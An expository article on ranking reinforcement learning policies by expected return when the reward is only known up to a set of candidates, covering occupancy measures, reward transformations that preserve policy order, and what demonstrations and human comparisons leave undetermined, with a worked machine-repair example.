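# Choosing policies by expected return when the reward is ambiguous

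## What does a policy's expected return measure, and what is an ambiguous reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and a designer chooses the rule that sets it so that a high total reflects good behaviour. This rule is often hard to write down. Regan and Boutilier (2012) give three reasons in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. People find it very difficult to turn their preferences into exact numbers. They would have to do so for every situation and every action. They also tend to confuse how good an action is in itself with how good the resulting situations are.

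A reward is ambiguous when the designer can only narrow it to a collection of candidates. More data may not resolve the ambiguity, because several rewards can fit even an infinite supply of demonstrations or comparisons equally well, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Understanding what the designer can still do first requires the expected return J, the quantity that reinforcement learning uses to compare ways of behaving.

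### Decision processes and trajectories

The standard model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probability P(s' | s, a) of arriving in state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward R, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

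In a small example, a machine is either working or broken. While it works, its operator can run it fast, which gives a reward of 5 but breaks it with probability 1/2 before the next step, or run it slowly, which gives a reward of 3 and never breaks it. When it is broken, the operator can repair it, so that it works again at the next step, or wait, which leaves it broken. Either choice gives a reward of −2. The machine starts out working, and the discount factor γ is 1/2, which is unusually low but keeps the arithmetic simple.

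A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) starts from the most general form, in which the choice can depend on everything that has happened so far and can be random. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy involves no chance. Simpler policies have practical advantages. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where a doctor would struggle to explain why a therapy was chosen at random.

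Once the operator fixes a policy, each run of the process produces a trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions, which can differ from run to run. The probability that a trajectory begins with a particular sequence is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each action under the policy, and each transition. Under the policy "run fast, repair when broken", the first three states are working–working–working with probability 1/4, working–working–broken with probability 1/4, and working–broken–working with probability 1/2. A policy and an environment together thus determine a probability distribution over trajectories, which does not depend on the reward.

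### Expected return as occupancy times reward

The return G of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …, and the expected return J(π) of a policy π is the average of G over the trajectories that π produces. When there are several reward functions, J_R denotes the expected return under R. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) calls J the evaluation function. Ranking all policies by J gives the policy order.

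Averaging over infinitely many trajectories sounds laborious, but a change in the order of summation makes it manageable. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ · (average reward at step t) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · R(s, a).

Now collect everything that multiplies one particular R(s, a):

J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ η(s, a) · R(s, a), where η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The numbers η(s, a) make up the policy's occupancy measure. They count, with discounting, how often the policy takes each action in each state. J is the inner product of this list with the list of rewards. (If the reward also depends on the next state, R(s, a) stands for its average over the next states.)

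For "run fast, repair when broken", the machine is working at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1, 1/2, 3/4 and 5/8. Weighted by the discounts 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, these first four steps contribute about 1.52 to the discounted working time. To get the exact total over all steps, we use the fact that the discounted time in a state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted flow into it, including from itself. If w is the discounted time spent working and b the discounted time spent broken, then w = 1 + ½(½w + b) and b = ½ · ½w, which gives w = 1.6 and b = 0.4. The expected return is therefore J = 1.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−2) = 7.2. The same calculation for the other deterministic policies gives the rest of this table.

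| Policy | η(working, fast) | η(working, slow) | η(broken, repair) | η(broken, wait) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast, then repair | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.2 |
| fast, then wait | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 5.33 |
| slow | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Every row of occupancies adds up to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ). Some papers, such as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025), multiply the occupancies by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. This rescales every J by the same factor and does not change the ranking of policies.

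*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes computing J in two steps. The first maps the policy to its occupancy measure and does not depend on the reward. The second maps the occupancy measure to a number, using a linear function given by the reward. This separation is useful when the reward is ambiguous, because one can compute a policy's occupancies once and score them against any number of candidate rewards. J is also linear in the reward, so if the true reward differs from an estimate by some error, J differs by exactly the inner product of the occupancies with that error.

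### The polytope of attainable occupancies

Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The machine cannot spend time broken without first having run fast. The bookkeeping equations, one for each state, express all such restrictions:

Σₐ η(s', a) = Pr(s₀ = s') + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s' | s, a) η(s, a).

These equations, together with the requirement that no η(s, a) be negative, describe exactly the occupancies that policies can attain. Linear constraints of this kind define a convex polytope, a flat-sided body with finitely many corners. The machine has four occupancies and two equations, so its polytope is two-dimensional. It is a triangle whose corners are the three rows of the table. The four deterministic policies give only three corners because the machine never breaks under "slow, then repair" or "slow, then wait", so those two policies behave identically.

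Given a policy's occupancies η, the stationary policy that chooses action a in state s with probability η(s, a) / Σₐ' η(s, a') has the same occupancies. It can choose any action in states that the original policy never visits. A stationary policy can therefore match the occupancies, and so the expected return J, of any policy with memory.

Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin once at the start to choose between running fast (with repairs) and running slowly for ever. The occupancies are then midway between two corners, at 0.8 for running fast, 1 for running slowly and 0.2 for repairs. J is also at the midpoint, 6.6. By the division rule, a stationary policy that runs fast with probability 0.8/1.8 = 4/9 whenever the machine works has the same J. Tossing a fair coin at every working step instead gives a J of about 6.67. J is linear in the occupancies but not in the action probabilities,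 because a policy that acts repeatedly multiplies those probabilities together. Grand-Clément stresses that J therefore need not be concave in the action probabilities, which makes it difficult to optimise over them directly. On the polytope, the same problem is a linear program, which standard solvers handle well.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that every attainable occupancy measure is a weighted average of the deterministic ones. They start with a random policy and choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions the random policy also uses. From the random policy's occupancies, they subtract the largest share of the deterministic policy's occupancies that leaves no entry negative. The remainder, once rescaled, is also attainable and involves fewer random choices. Repeating this step eventually leaves only deterministic policies.

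In the picture, a reward is a direction, and policies with equal J lie on parallel lines across the triangle (parallel planes in larger problems). The best policy lies where the line with the highest J still touches the polytope. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so with one known reward some deterministic policy is always optimal. Changing the reward's direction tilts the lines and may make a different corner optimal. The polytope stays fixed as long as the transition probabilities and the starting distribution do, so uncertainty about rewards is easier to picture than uncertainty about the environment, where the polytope can change too.

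### Candidate rewards

The ambiguity set is the set of reward functions consistent with what is known. Papers on reward learning, where an algorithm infers the reward from data, also call it the feasible set.

The simplest set of possible rewards gives each R(s, a) a lower and an upper bound. For example, the operator might know every reward except the one for repairs, and know only that it lies between −6 and −2. More generally, Regan and Boutilier let the set be a polytope, which contains every reward vector r that satisfies a system of linear inequalities Cr ≤ d. An inequality can then relate different rewards, for instance by requiring that the reward for a repair be no higher than the reward for waiting. The set can also be a finite list of candidates, which is natural when a few people or a few fitted models give different rewards.

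The set is often a neighbourhood of a best estimate. Ellipsoids are common, as *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) notes. For language models trained on a reward learned from human feedback, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a separate ball around the learned reward for each prompt. Karwowski and colleagues measure closeness by angle instead of distance. Their set contains all rewards of a given magnitude whose direction, seen within the space of the polytope, is at most θ away from that of the proxy reward, the one actually optimised. Rewards that are close by angle can be far apart by distance. For example, a reward and its double point the same way and rank all policies alike, but may be far apart as lists of numbers.

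A posterior distribution carries more information than any of these. It assigns a probability to each candidate, say 3/4 to a repair reward of −2 and 1/4 to −6, whereas a set alone gives no grounds for calling one member more likely than another. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the same distinction for unknown transition probabilities, between models that allow a set of plausible values and models that treat the values as random variables.

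The set of possible rewards must be bounded, whatever its shape, for worst cases to be useful in comparing policies. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which an expert demonstrates a policy in one environment and the learner must act in another. The rewards that fit the demonstration can have arbitrarily large entries, so for every policy in the new environment, some of these rewards make the loss arbitrarily large. Every policy then has an infinite worst-case loss, so worst-case loss can't rank the policies. Restricting each reward entry to a fixed range solves this problem, but the data don't determine the range.

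Uncertainty about the reward is separate from uncertainty about what will happen. Suppose that running slowly earned 3.6. Both "slow" and "fast, then repair" would have J = 7.2, so they would rank equally. The slow policy returns exactly 7.2 on every run, while the fast one returns anything from 5.33 to 10, depending on the breakdowns, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. J is an average, so it doesn't reflect this spread. Now suppose instead that the reward for running slowly lies somewhere between 3 and 4. The slow policy still produces the same trajectory every time, but its J may be anything from 6 to 8. Repeating the run averages out the luck of breakdowns but doesn't help the operator learn the reward for running slowly.

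A decision maker can care about one of these uncertainties and not the other. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes a decision maker who is unsure of the transition probabilities as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse". Such a decision maker is content to judge outcomes by their average but wary of not knowing which model generates them. Anyone who compares policies by J across a set of rewards takes the same position. A designer who is worried about a single disastrous run needs a measure other than J, even when the reward is certain.

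### Regret and a three-action example

A low J may mean that the policy is poor or that the reward is stingy to every policy. Regret removes the second possibility. It is the best attainable J under a reward minus the J of the chosen policy under the same reward:

regret of π under R = max over π' of J_R(π') − J_R(π).

With the machine's original numbers, "fast, then repair" is optimal at 7.2, so "slow" has a regret of 7.2 − 6 = 1.2. If a repair costs 6 instead of 2, "fast, then repair" drops to 1.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = 5.6. The slow policy is then the best, still at 6, and the fast one has a regret of 0.4. The two policies are equally good at a repair cost of 5. When the reward is known, minimising regret is equivalent to maximising J, because the best attainable J is a constant. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two objectives can select different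 policies when the parameters are uncertain, because the best attainable J then changes with the candidate. Choosing a single policy from a table of J or regret values requires a decision criterion, a topic treated below.

Most of what can go right or wrong in that choice already appears when the agent acts only once. Let there be one state and three actions, a, b and c, after which the process ends. A language model that answers a prompt fits this form, with the prompt as the state and each possible reply as an action. The occupancy measure is then simply the list of probabilities (p_a, p_b, p_c) with which the policy picks the actions, and the polytope is the triangle with corners "always a", "always b" and "always c". Two candidate rewards remain possible:

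| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| R2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

So J_R1 = 10p_a + 5p_c and J_R2 = 6p_b + 4p_c. Under R1 the best policy always takes a, and its J is 10. Under R2 the best policy always takes b, and its J is 6.

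## Which changes to a reward leave the ranking of policies unchanged?

R1 and R2 in the three-action example have different best actions, so it matters which is true, but for many other pairs of rewards it doesn't. For example, R1 gives 10 for a, 0 for b and 5 for c. Dividing each value by 5 and adding 1 produces a reward that gives 3 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. Every policy's J under this new reward is also one fifth of its J under R1, plus 1, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way. A designer who didn't know which of the two was true could optimise either one and get the same policy.

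In longer decision processes, rewards can differ in less obvious ways and still rank policies the same way. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that every such difference is some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution.

### Positive scaling

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same number c > 0. The return of a trajectory is a sum of rewards, so scaling also multiplies the return, and therefore J, by c. If the machine's rewards double, for example, the J of "fast, then repair" goes from 7.2 to 14.4.

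A negative c reverses the ranking. Skalse and colleagues use this fact in *STARC* to show that numerical closeness is a poor guide to whether two rewards agree. If ε is tiny, εR and −εR are almost equal numerically, but they rank policies in opposite orders (unless R is constant). A later section covers better measures of distance.

Scaling a reward also multiplies regrets by the same factor, so doubling the reward raises the slow policy's regret from 1.2 to 2.4. This makes no difference to an operator who considers one reward at a time. But doubling only one candidate in an ambiguity set can change which candidate gives the largest regret, and therefore which policy a worst-case criterion selects.

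### Potential shaping

Designers often add rewards for intermediate progress, because an agent that earns a reward only at the end of a task may take a long time to find it. These additions can change which policy is best. Suppose again that a repair costs 6, so that running slowly is best. To teach the agent to repair promptly, the designer adds a bonus of 2 for each repair. The J of "fast, then repair" rises from 5.6 to 6.4, above the slow policy's 6, so the agent now earns more by running the machine fast and collecting the bonuses. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of added rewards to bonuses that do not come from a potential.

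A potential is a function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping replaces the reward of each transition by

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

With Φ(working) = 4 and Φ(broken) = 0, a repair again earns an extra ½ · 4 − 0 = 2. But a breakdown now adds 0 − 4 = −4, while a step on which the machine keeps working adds ½ · 4 − 4 = −2. Over two steps, a breakdown followed by a repair adds −4 + ½ · 2 = −3, and two steps in working order add −2 + ½ · (−2) = −3. These totals are equal, so the agent gains nothing by breaking the machine.

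The same cancellation happens on every trajectory. With their discounts, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potentials between Φ(s₀) and Φ(sₙ) cancel, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that shaping changes the return of a trajectory by −Φ(s₀) and J by −E[Φ(s₀)], the average over starting states. A policy does not affect the starting state, so the shift is the same for all policies. The machine always starts out working, so with its original rewards every J falls by 4. Regrets stay the same because the best attainable J also falls by 4.

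Adding a constant k to every reward is a special case, with Φ(s) = −k/(1 − γ) in every state. For the machine, adding 1 to every reward raises every J by 2. Adding a constant can change the ranking if the agent can choose when the process ends, because a constant bonus per step then rewards it for delaying the end. Potentials therefore need a separate rule for terminal states, after which no more reward arrives, and Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be zero there.

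A well-chosen potential can make learning much easier. The highest expected return is 7.2 from the working state and −2 + ½ · 7.2 = 1.6 from the broken one. With these two numbers as the potential, running fast and repairing both earn 0 on average, running slowly earns −0.6 and waiting earns −2.8. The agent can now find the best action in each state from the immediate reward alone. Each policy's J becomes minus its regret: 0 for "fast, then repair", −1.87 for "fast, then wait" and −1.2 for "slow". A designer who knew these values in advance would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential has to be a rough guess. Ng and colleagues show how to construct one from the distance to a goal or from subgoals.

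### S'-redistribution

The reward can also depend on the state that an action leads to. S'-redistribution changes R(s, a, s') across the possible next states s' but keeps the same average for each state and action, weighted by the transition probabilities. For example, a fast step could earn 8 if the machine keeps working and 2 if it breaks, instead of 5 in both cases. Each outcome has probability 1/2, so the average is still 5. J depends on the reward only through these averages, so J stays the same for every policy.

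The returns of individual runs do change. The return of "fast, then repair" now lies between 1.33 and 16, a wider range than before. The reward for a transition that never happens, such as a breakdown while running slowly, can take any value.

Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from positive scaling, potential shaping is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the decision process. Without such assumptions, any other change may make a suboptimal policy look best. S'-redistribution is consistent with this result because it assumes particular transition probabilities. If the machine broke down less often, the rewards of 8 and 2 would no longer average 5. A later section covers such changes in the environment.

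Many papers let the reward depend only on the state and the action. S'-redistribution alone then cannot change the reward, and shaping alone requires a constant potential. But Skalse and Abate note that combining the two still allows any potential, because redistribution can replace the shaped reward with its average over next states, R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s). The table uses these averages.

| Machine's reward | fast | slow | repair | wait | J, fast then repair | J, fast then wait | J, slow |
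|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 5 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 7.2 | 5.33 | 6 |
| doubled | 10 | 6 | −4 | −4 | 14.4 | 10.67 | 12 |
| shaped, Φ(working) = 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 3.2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| redistributed (8 or 2) | 5 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 7.2 | 5.33 | 6 |

Repairing and waiting earn the same under the original reward, but repairing earns 2 more after shaping. This difference doesn't affect any choice between policies, though someone comparing the two rewards entry by entry might wrongly conclude that shaping makes repairs more desirable.

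### Why no other change preserves the order

Two rewards give the same policy order if, for every pair of policies π and π', J₁(π) > J₁(π') exactly when J₂(π) > J₂(π'). Skalse and Abate proved that, in decision processes with finitely many states and actions where every state is reachable, this holds if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution turns one reward into the other.

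The "if" part follows from the calculations above. Scaling multiplies J by a positive number, shaping adds a constant, and redistribution doesn't change J. Any combination therefore gives J₂ = aJ₁ + b with a > 0, which preserves the ranking of policies.

For the "only if" part, suppose that some reward R₂ orders the machine's policies the same way as the original reward R₁. Under R₁, the slow policy's J of 6 lies 5/14 of the way from the worst J (5.33) to the best (7.2). Some policy has occupancies equal to 5/14 of those of "fast, then repair" plus 9/14 of those of "fast, then wait". Its J under R₁ is also 6, so it ties with the slow policy under R₁ and must tie with it under R₂ as well. Because J₂ is also linear in the occupancies, the slow policy's J₂ must lie 5/14 of the way from the worst J₂ to the best. The same argument fixes the relative position of every other policy. Only the worst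 J₂ and the gap between worst and best remain free, so J₂ = aJ₁ + b. In the triangle, a reward's ties determine its lines of equal J, and two rewards with the same lines and the same uphill side can differ only in the J values on those lines.

This argument depends on including policies that mix the deterministic ones. If the reward for running slowly were 3.5 instead of 3, the slow policy's J would be 7, and the three deterministic policies would keep their order. But an even mixture of the two fast policies has a J of 6.27, so it ranks above the slow policy under the original reward and below it under the new one.

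It remains to show that J₂ = aJ₁ + b leaves no room for any other difference between the rewards. Scale R₁ by a, then shape it so that every J rises by b, and call the result R₃. R₂ and R₃ now give every policy the same J, so their difference D has an inner product of zero with every attainable occupancy measure. Skalse and Abate count the dimensions of the space of such differences. For the machine the count goes as follows:

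- A reward that may depend on the next state consists of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 numbers.
- The triangle of occupancies is two-dimensional, and its plane misses the origin because the occupancies always add up to 2. It therefore contains three linearly independent occupancy measures. Each imposes one equation on D, which leaves 8 − 3 = 5 dimensions.
- S'-redistribution provides four dimensions, one for each pair of a state and an action. Shaping that leaves J unchanged needs Φ(working) = 0, since the machine starts out working, but Φ(broken) is free, which provides one more.

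Only the zero change is both a redistribution and a shaping, so the dimensions add up to 5. Redistributions and shapings therefore span the whole space, and D must be the sum of one of each.

If the potential can also take any value in the working state, six of the eight dimensions have no effect on the order. Scaling removes one of the remaining two, so the order of the machine's policies depends only on an angle, the direction of the reward within the plane of the triangle. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward has 400 numbers, but by the same count only 30 dimensions affect the order, or 29 after scaling. An ambiguity set can therefore be a very large set of reward functions and still contain few different policy orders.

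The three changes involve the transition probabilities and the discount factor but not the starting distribution. Skalse and Abate point out that if two rewards agree on the ranking of policies for one starting distribution, they also agree for any other.

When two rewards point in different directions within the plane, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, because from a policy inside the triangle, some direction raises one J and lowers the other. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues cite the general result that if two rewards never rank any pair of policies in opposite orders, either they rank all policies the same way or at least one of them gives every policy the same J. So almost any error in a learned reward, however small, will reverse the ranking of some policies.

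### Rewards that share only their optimal policies

A designer who is sure to find the best policy, and will use no other, doesn't need the whole order. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes are harmless in this case and call them optimality-preserving transformations. R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ of states for which

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁. The average is over the next state s'.

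Under the condition, Ψ(s) is the maximum of the left-hand side over all actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation, and its only solution is the highest expected return from each state under R₂. The actions that give equality are therefore the optimal actions under R₂, and the condition requires them to be the same as the optimal actions under R₁. This requirement applies in every state, even one that the best policy never enters.

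We can also use the condition to build such rewards. We choose any Ψ, give each optimal action the average reward that makes the two sides equal, and give every other action less than the reward that would make them equal for that action. For the machine, suppose Ψ(working) = 8 and Ψ(broken) = 4. Running fast must then earn 8 − ½(½ · 8 + ½ · 4) = 5, and a repair must earn 4 − ½ · 8 = 0. Running slowly can earn anything below 8 − ½ · 8 = 4, and waiting can earn anything below 4 − ½ · 4 = 2. Suppose both earn 1.

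Under this new reward, "fast, then repair" is still the best policy, with a J of 8. But "slow", which came second under the original reward, now has a J of 2 and ranks below "fast, then wait", which has a J of 7.33.

Scaling, shaping and redistribution all meet the condition on Ψ, but so do many other changes. A reward's direction can usually turn through a range of angles before a different corner of the triangle becomes best, while the full order of policies fixes the direction exactly. Errors in the reward are therefore less likely to change the optimal policy than the order. The original reward for running slowly can rise from 3 to anything below 3.6, or fall by any amount, without changing which policy is best, but any such change on its own alters the order. When a reward is learned from demonstrations of optimal behaviour, the data can at most narrow it down to the larger class of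 rewards that share the same optimal policies.

If training stops early, a new reward that shares an optimal policy with the original can still leave the agent with a worse policy under the original. Suppose an agent starts with the slow policy and trains on the new reward. Running fast raises its J under that reward from 2 to 7.33, even if it then leaves the machine broken. Waiting earns 1 at once and a repair earns 0, so the agent may need much longer to discover that repairs lead to a higher return later. If training stops before then, the agent follows "fast, then wait". Its J under the original reward falls from 6 to 5.33, although complete training would have raised it to 7.2.

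If a reward gives the same policy order as the original, any step that raises the expected return J under one also raises it under the other. Reinforcement learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the entire order.

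## What do demonstrations and comparisons leave undetermined?

A designer who can't write down a reward can try to learn one from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two trajectories and say which is better, and the algorithm looks for a reward that fits their answers. Even with unlimited data, several rewards may fit. Skalse and Abate point out that people can do the same thing for different reasons, so their behaviour alone can't show which reason they had.

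### Invariance partitions and the refinement test

Skalse and colleagues describe a data source as a function f that takes a reward R and returns what unlimited data from that source would reveal. For demonstrations, f(R) is the policy of an expert whose reward is R. For comparisons, it is a table of how often a labeller prefers each trajectory to every other. If the true reward is R\*, a learner with unlimited data knows f(R\*) and may settle on any reward R' for which f(R') = f(R\*).

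The invariance partition of f groups rewards into cells, with two rewards in the same cell exactly when they produce the same data. With unlimited data, the learner can identify the cell that contains the true reward but cannot distinguish that reward from the others in the cell, so the cell is the ambiguity set.

We can also treat a use of the learned reward as a function g, where g(R) might be the set of optimal policies under R, or the policy order. The ambiguity is harmless for this use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂) for all rewards R₁ and R₂. In other words, the partition of f refines that of g, meaning that every cell of f lies inside a single cell of g.

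For example, the previous section described a reward that keeps "fast, then repair" as the machine's best policy but ranks "slow" below "fast, then wait". An optimal expert acts the same under this reward as under the original, so the two rewards share a cell. This is harmless if the operator only wants the best policy, but the demonstrations fail the test for the policy order. A biologist who wants to know what an animal prefers needs even more than the policy order, while someone who only wants to imitate the animal may not mind getting its motives wrong.

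The test gives only a pass or a fail, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that it can fail over a trivial difference. In their example, the rewards (1, 0, 0) and (1 − Δ, 1, 0) over three actions both fit the data. Their best actions differ, so the test fails however small Δ is, yet an agent that always takes the first action loses at most Δ. They therefore prefer to measure the possible loss, which a later section covers.

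### Results for the common sources

The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for the usual data sources. The last two columns show whether unlimited data from each source are enough to find the optimal policy and the ordering of policies in the same environment.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Optimal policy | Policy order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert who sometimes takes each optimal action | optimality-preserving transformations | yes | no |
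| Boltzmann-rational expert | potential shaping, S'-redistribution | yes | yes |
| Entropy-maximising expert | potential shaping, S'-redistribution | yes | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | shaping with the same potential in all starting states; any change to unreachable transitions | yes | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | any change to impossible transitions | yes | yes |
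| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | at least those for noisy comparisons, and positive scaling | not always | not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | between positive scaling and any change that keeps zero at zero and the order of rewards the same; any change to impossible transitions | not always | not always |
| Preferences over lotteries | those for noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, and positive scaling | yes | yes |

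Changes to unreachable or impossible transitions are harmless here because no policy ever collects those rewards.

### Experts who are optimal and experts who make mistakes

An optimal expert who takes every optimal action at least some of the time shows which actions are optimal in each state, but not how much worse the other actions are. Skalse and colleagues have to assume that the expert chooses the probabilities of the optimal actions without regard to anything else about the reward. Otherwise, an expert could in principle encode the entire reward in the decimal places of one probability.

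Recorded runs reveal less than the expert's full policy because they only cover the states the expert visits. Suppose that a repair costs 6, so the expert always runs the machine slowly and never breaks it. The runs don't show whether a broken machine is worth repairing. They still limit the possible rewards for repairing and waiting, because if the return from a broken machine were too high, the expert would have run the machine fast. If V is the best return from the broken state and the other rewards are as before, running fast is worth 5 + ½(½ · 6 + ½V). This must be less than 6, the return from running slowly, so V must be below −2. A reward of −10 for repairing and −2 for waiting gives V = −4, which is consistent with the runs but wrongly makes waiting the better choice. This mistake doesn't reduce the return if the machine starts out working, since the best policy under this reward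 never breaks it.

Real experts make mistakes, and most algorithms allow for this. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA\*(s, a)). The advantage A\*(s, a) is zero for an optimal action. For any other action, it is minus the return lost by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. A higher β means the expert avoids losses more reliably. With the machine's original rewards, the advantages are 0 for running fast, −0.6 for running slowly, 0 for repairing and −2.8 for waiting. If β = 1, the expert chooses fast over slow 65% of the time and repairing over waiting 94% of the time.

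The learner can calculate the advantages from these percentages. The logarithm of 35/65 gives an advantage of about −0.6 for running slowly, and the same calculation gives −2.8 for waiting. The previous section showed that the advantages, used as rewards, are a shaped version of the original reward, so they give the correct order of all policies. An expert who makes mistakes therefore reveals more than an optimal one, because it makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more return. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is unknown too, but scale doesn't affect the order.

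The advantages depend on the reward only through its average over next states, so S'-redistribution doesn't change them. Shaping raises or lowers the value of all actions in a state equally, so it doesn't change the advantages either.

An entropy-maximising expert maximises J plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus at each step is 1/β times the entropy of the expert's action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational expert, this expert takes its own future randomness into account when it evaluates an action. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and S'-redistribution are again the only changes to the reward that leave the expert's behaviour the same.

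The two models leave the same kind of ambiguity but can lead to different rewards. Suppose the learner sees the percentages above and believes that the expert maximises entropy with β = 1. One reward that fits is the logarithm of each action's probability: −0.44 for running fast, −1.04 for running slowly, −0.06 for repairing and −2.86 for waiting. The slow policy now has a regret of 1.35 instead of 1.2, and "fast, then wait" has a regret of 1.77 instead of 1.87. This changes the order of some mixtures of policies. Both models fit the observed behaviour perfectly, so more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't show the learner which one is right.

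### Why noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones

The usual model of a labeller who compares trajectories also assumes Boltzmann noise. The labeller prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ with probability

exp(βG(ξ₁)) / [exp(βG(ξ₁)) + exp(βG(ξ₂))].

The labeller is almost equally likely to choose either of two trajectories if their returns are close, and rarely chooses the one with the lower return if they are far apart. If p is the probability of preferring ξ₁ to ξ₂, then ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂)), so the learner can convert how often the labeller prefers ξ₁ into a difference in returns. Comparing every trajectory with one fixed trajectory gives all the returns up to a shared additive constant. Asking the labeller to state every return as a number would determine that constant but add no other information.

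Noisy comparisons also reveal some things that demonstrations can't. An S'-redistribution that makes a fast step earn 8 or 2 instead of 5 wouldn't change the behaviour of an expert who cares only about averages, but a labeller would see a larger gap between a lucky run and an unlucky one. This extra information isn't needed to rank policies by J in the same environment.

With language models, labellers typically compare replies to the same prompt. No comparison links one prompt to another, so the reward has a separate unknown constant for each prompt. Like potentials in the starting states, these constants don't affect the policy order.

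If labellers can also compare fragments of trajectories, they can reveal the reward of every possible transition exactly. The proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. With β = 1, a labeller who prefers one repair to an empty fragment 12% of the time reveals a reward of ln(0.12/0.88), or about −2, for the repair. But that is a strange comparison to ask a person to make, and if labellers only compare fragments of equal length, adding a constant to every reward changes none of their answers.

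A labeller who never makes mistakes provides less information about the reward than one with Boltzmann noise. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 3 under one reward and 0, 2 and 3 under another. Both rewards rank the trajectories the same way, so a noiseless labeller gives the same answers under either. Now suppose an agent chooses between a safe action, which always leads to the middle trajectory, and a risky one, which leads to the worst or the best with equal probability. The risky action has an expected return of 1.5 under both rewards, so it is better than the safe action under the first reward and worse under the second. The noiseless answers therefore don't determine the optimal policy. With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, the labeller would prefer the middle trajectory to the worst one 73% of the time under the first reward and 88% under the second, so enough repeated comparisons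 could distinguish the two rewards.

Noiseless comparisons determine the reward more precisely in some environments than in others. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the second action once has the same return as taking the first action twice, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In another example, only the first step earns a nonzero reward, and any positive value for that reward fits the comparisons equally well.

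Ties can even replace gambles if the labeller compares enough sequences. Suppose single steps can earn 0, 1 or 3 and γ = ½. Earning 1 at every step gives a return of 2. Alternating between 0 and 3, starting with 0, also gives 3 · (½ + ⅛ + …) = 2. If the step that earns 1 earned 2 instead, repeating it would give 4, and the tie would disappear. A proof in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses such patterns to divide the discounted weight between two steps in any proportion. If two rewards rank all such sequences the same way, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. The argument requires a discount factor of at least ½, and the labeller has to judge every conceivable sequence, including those the environment can't produce.

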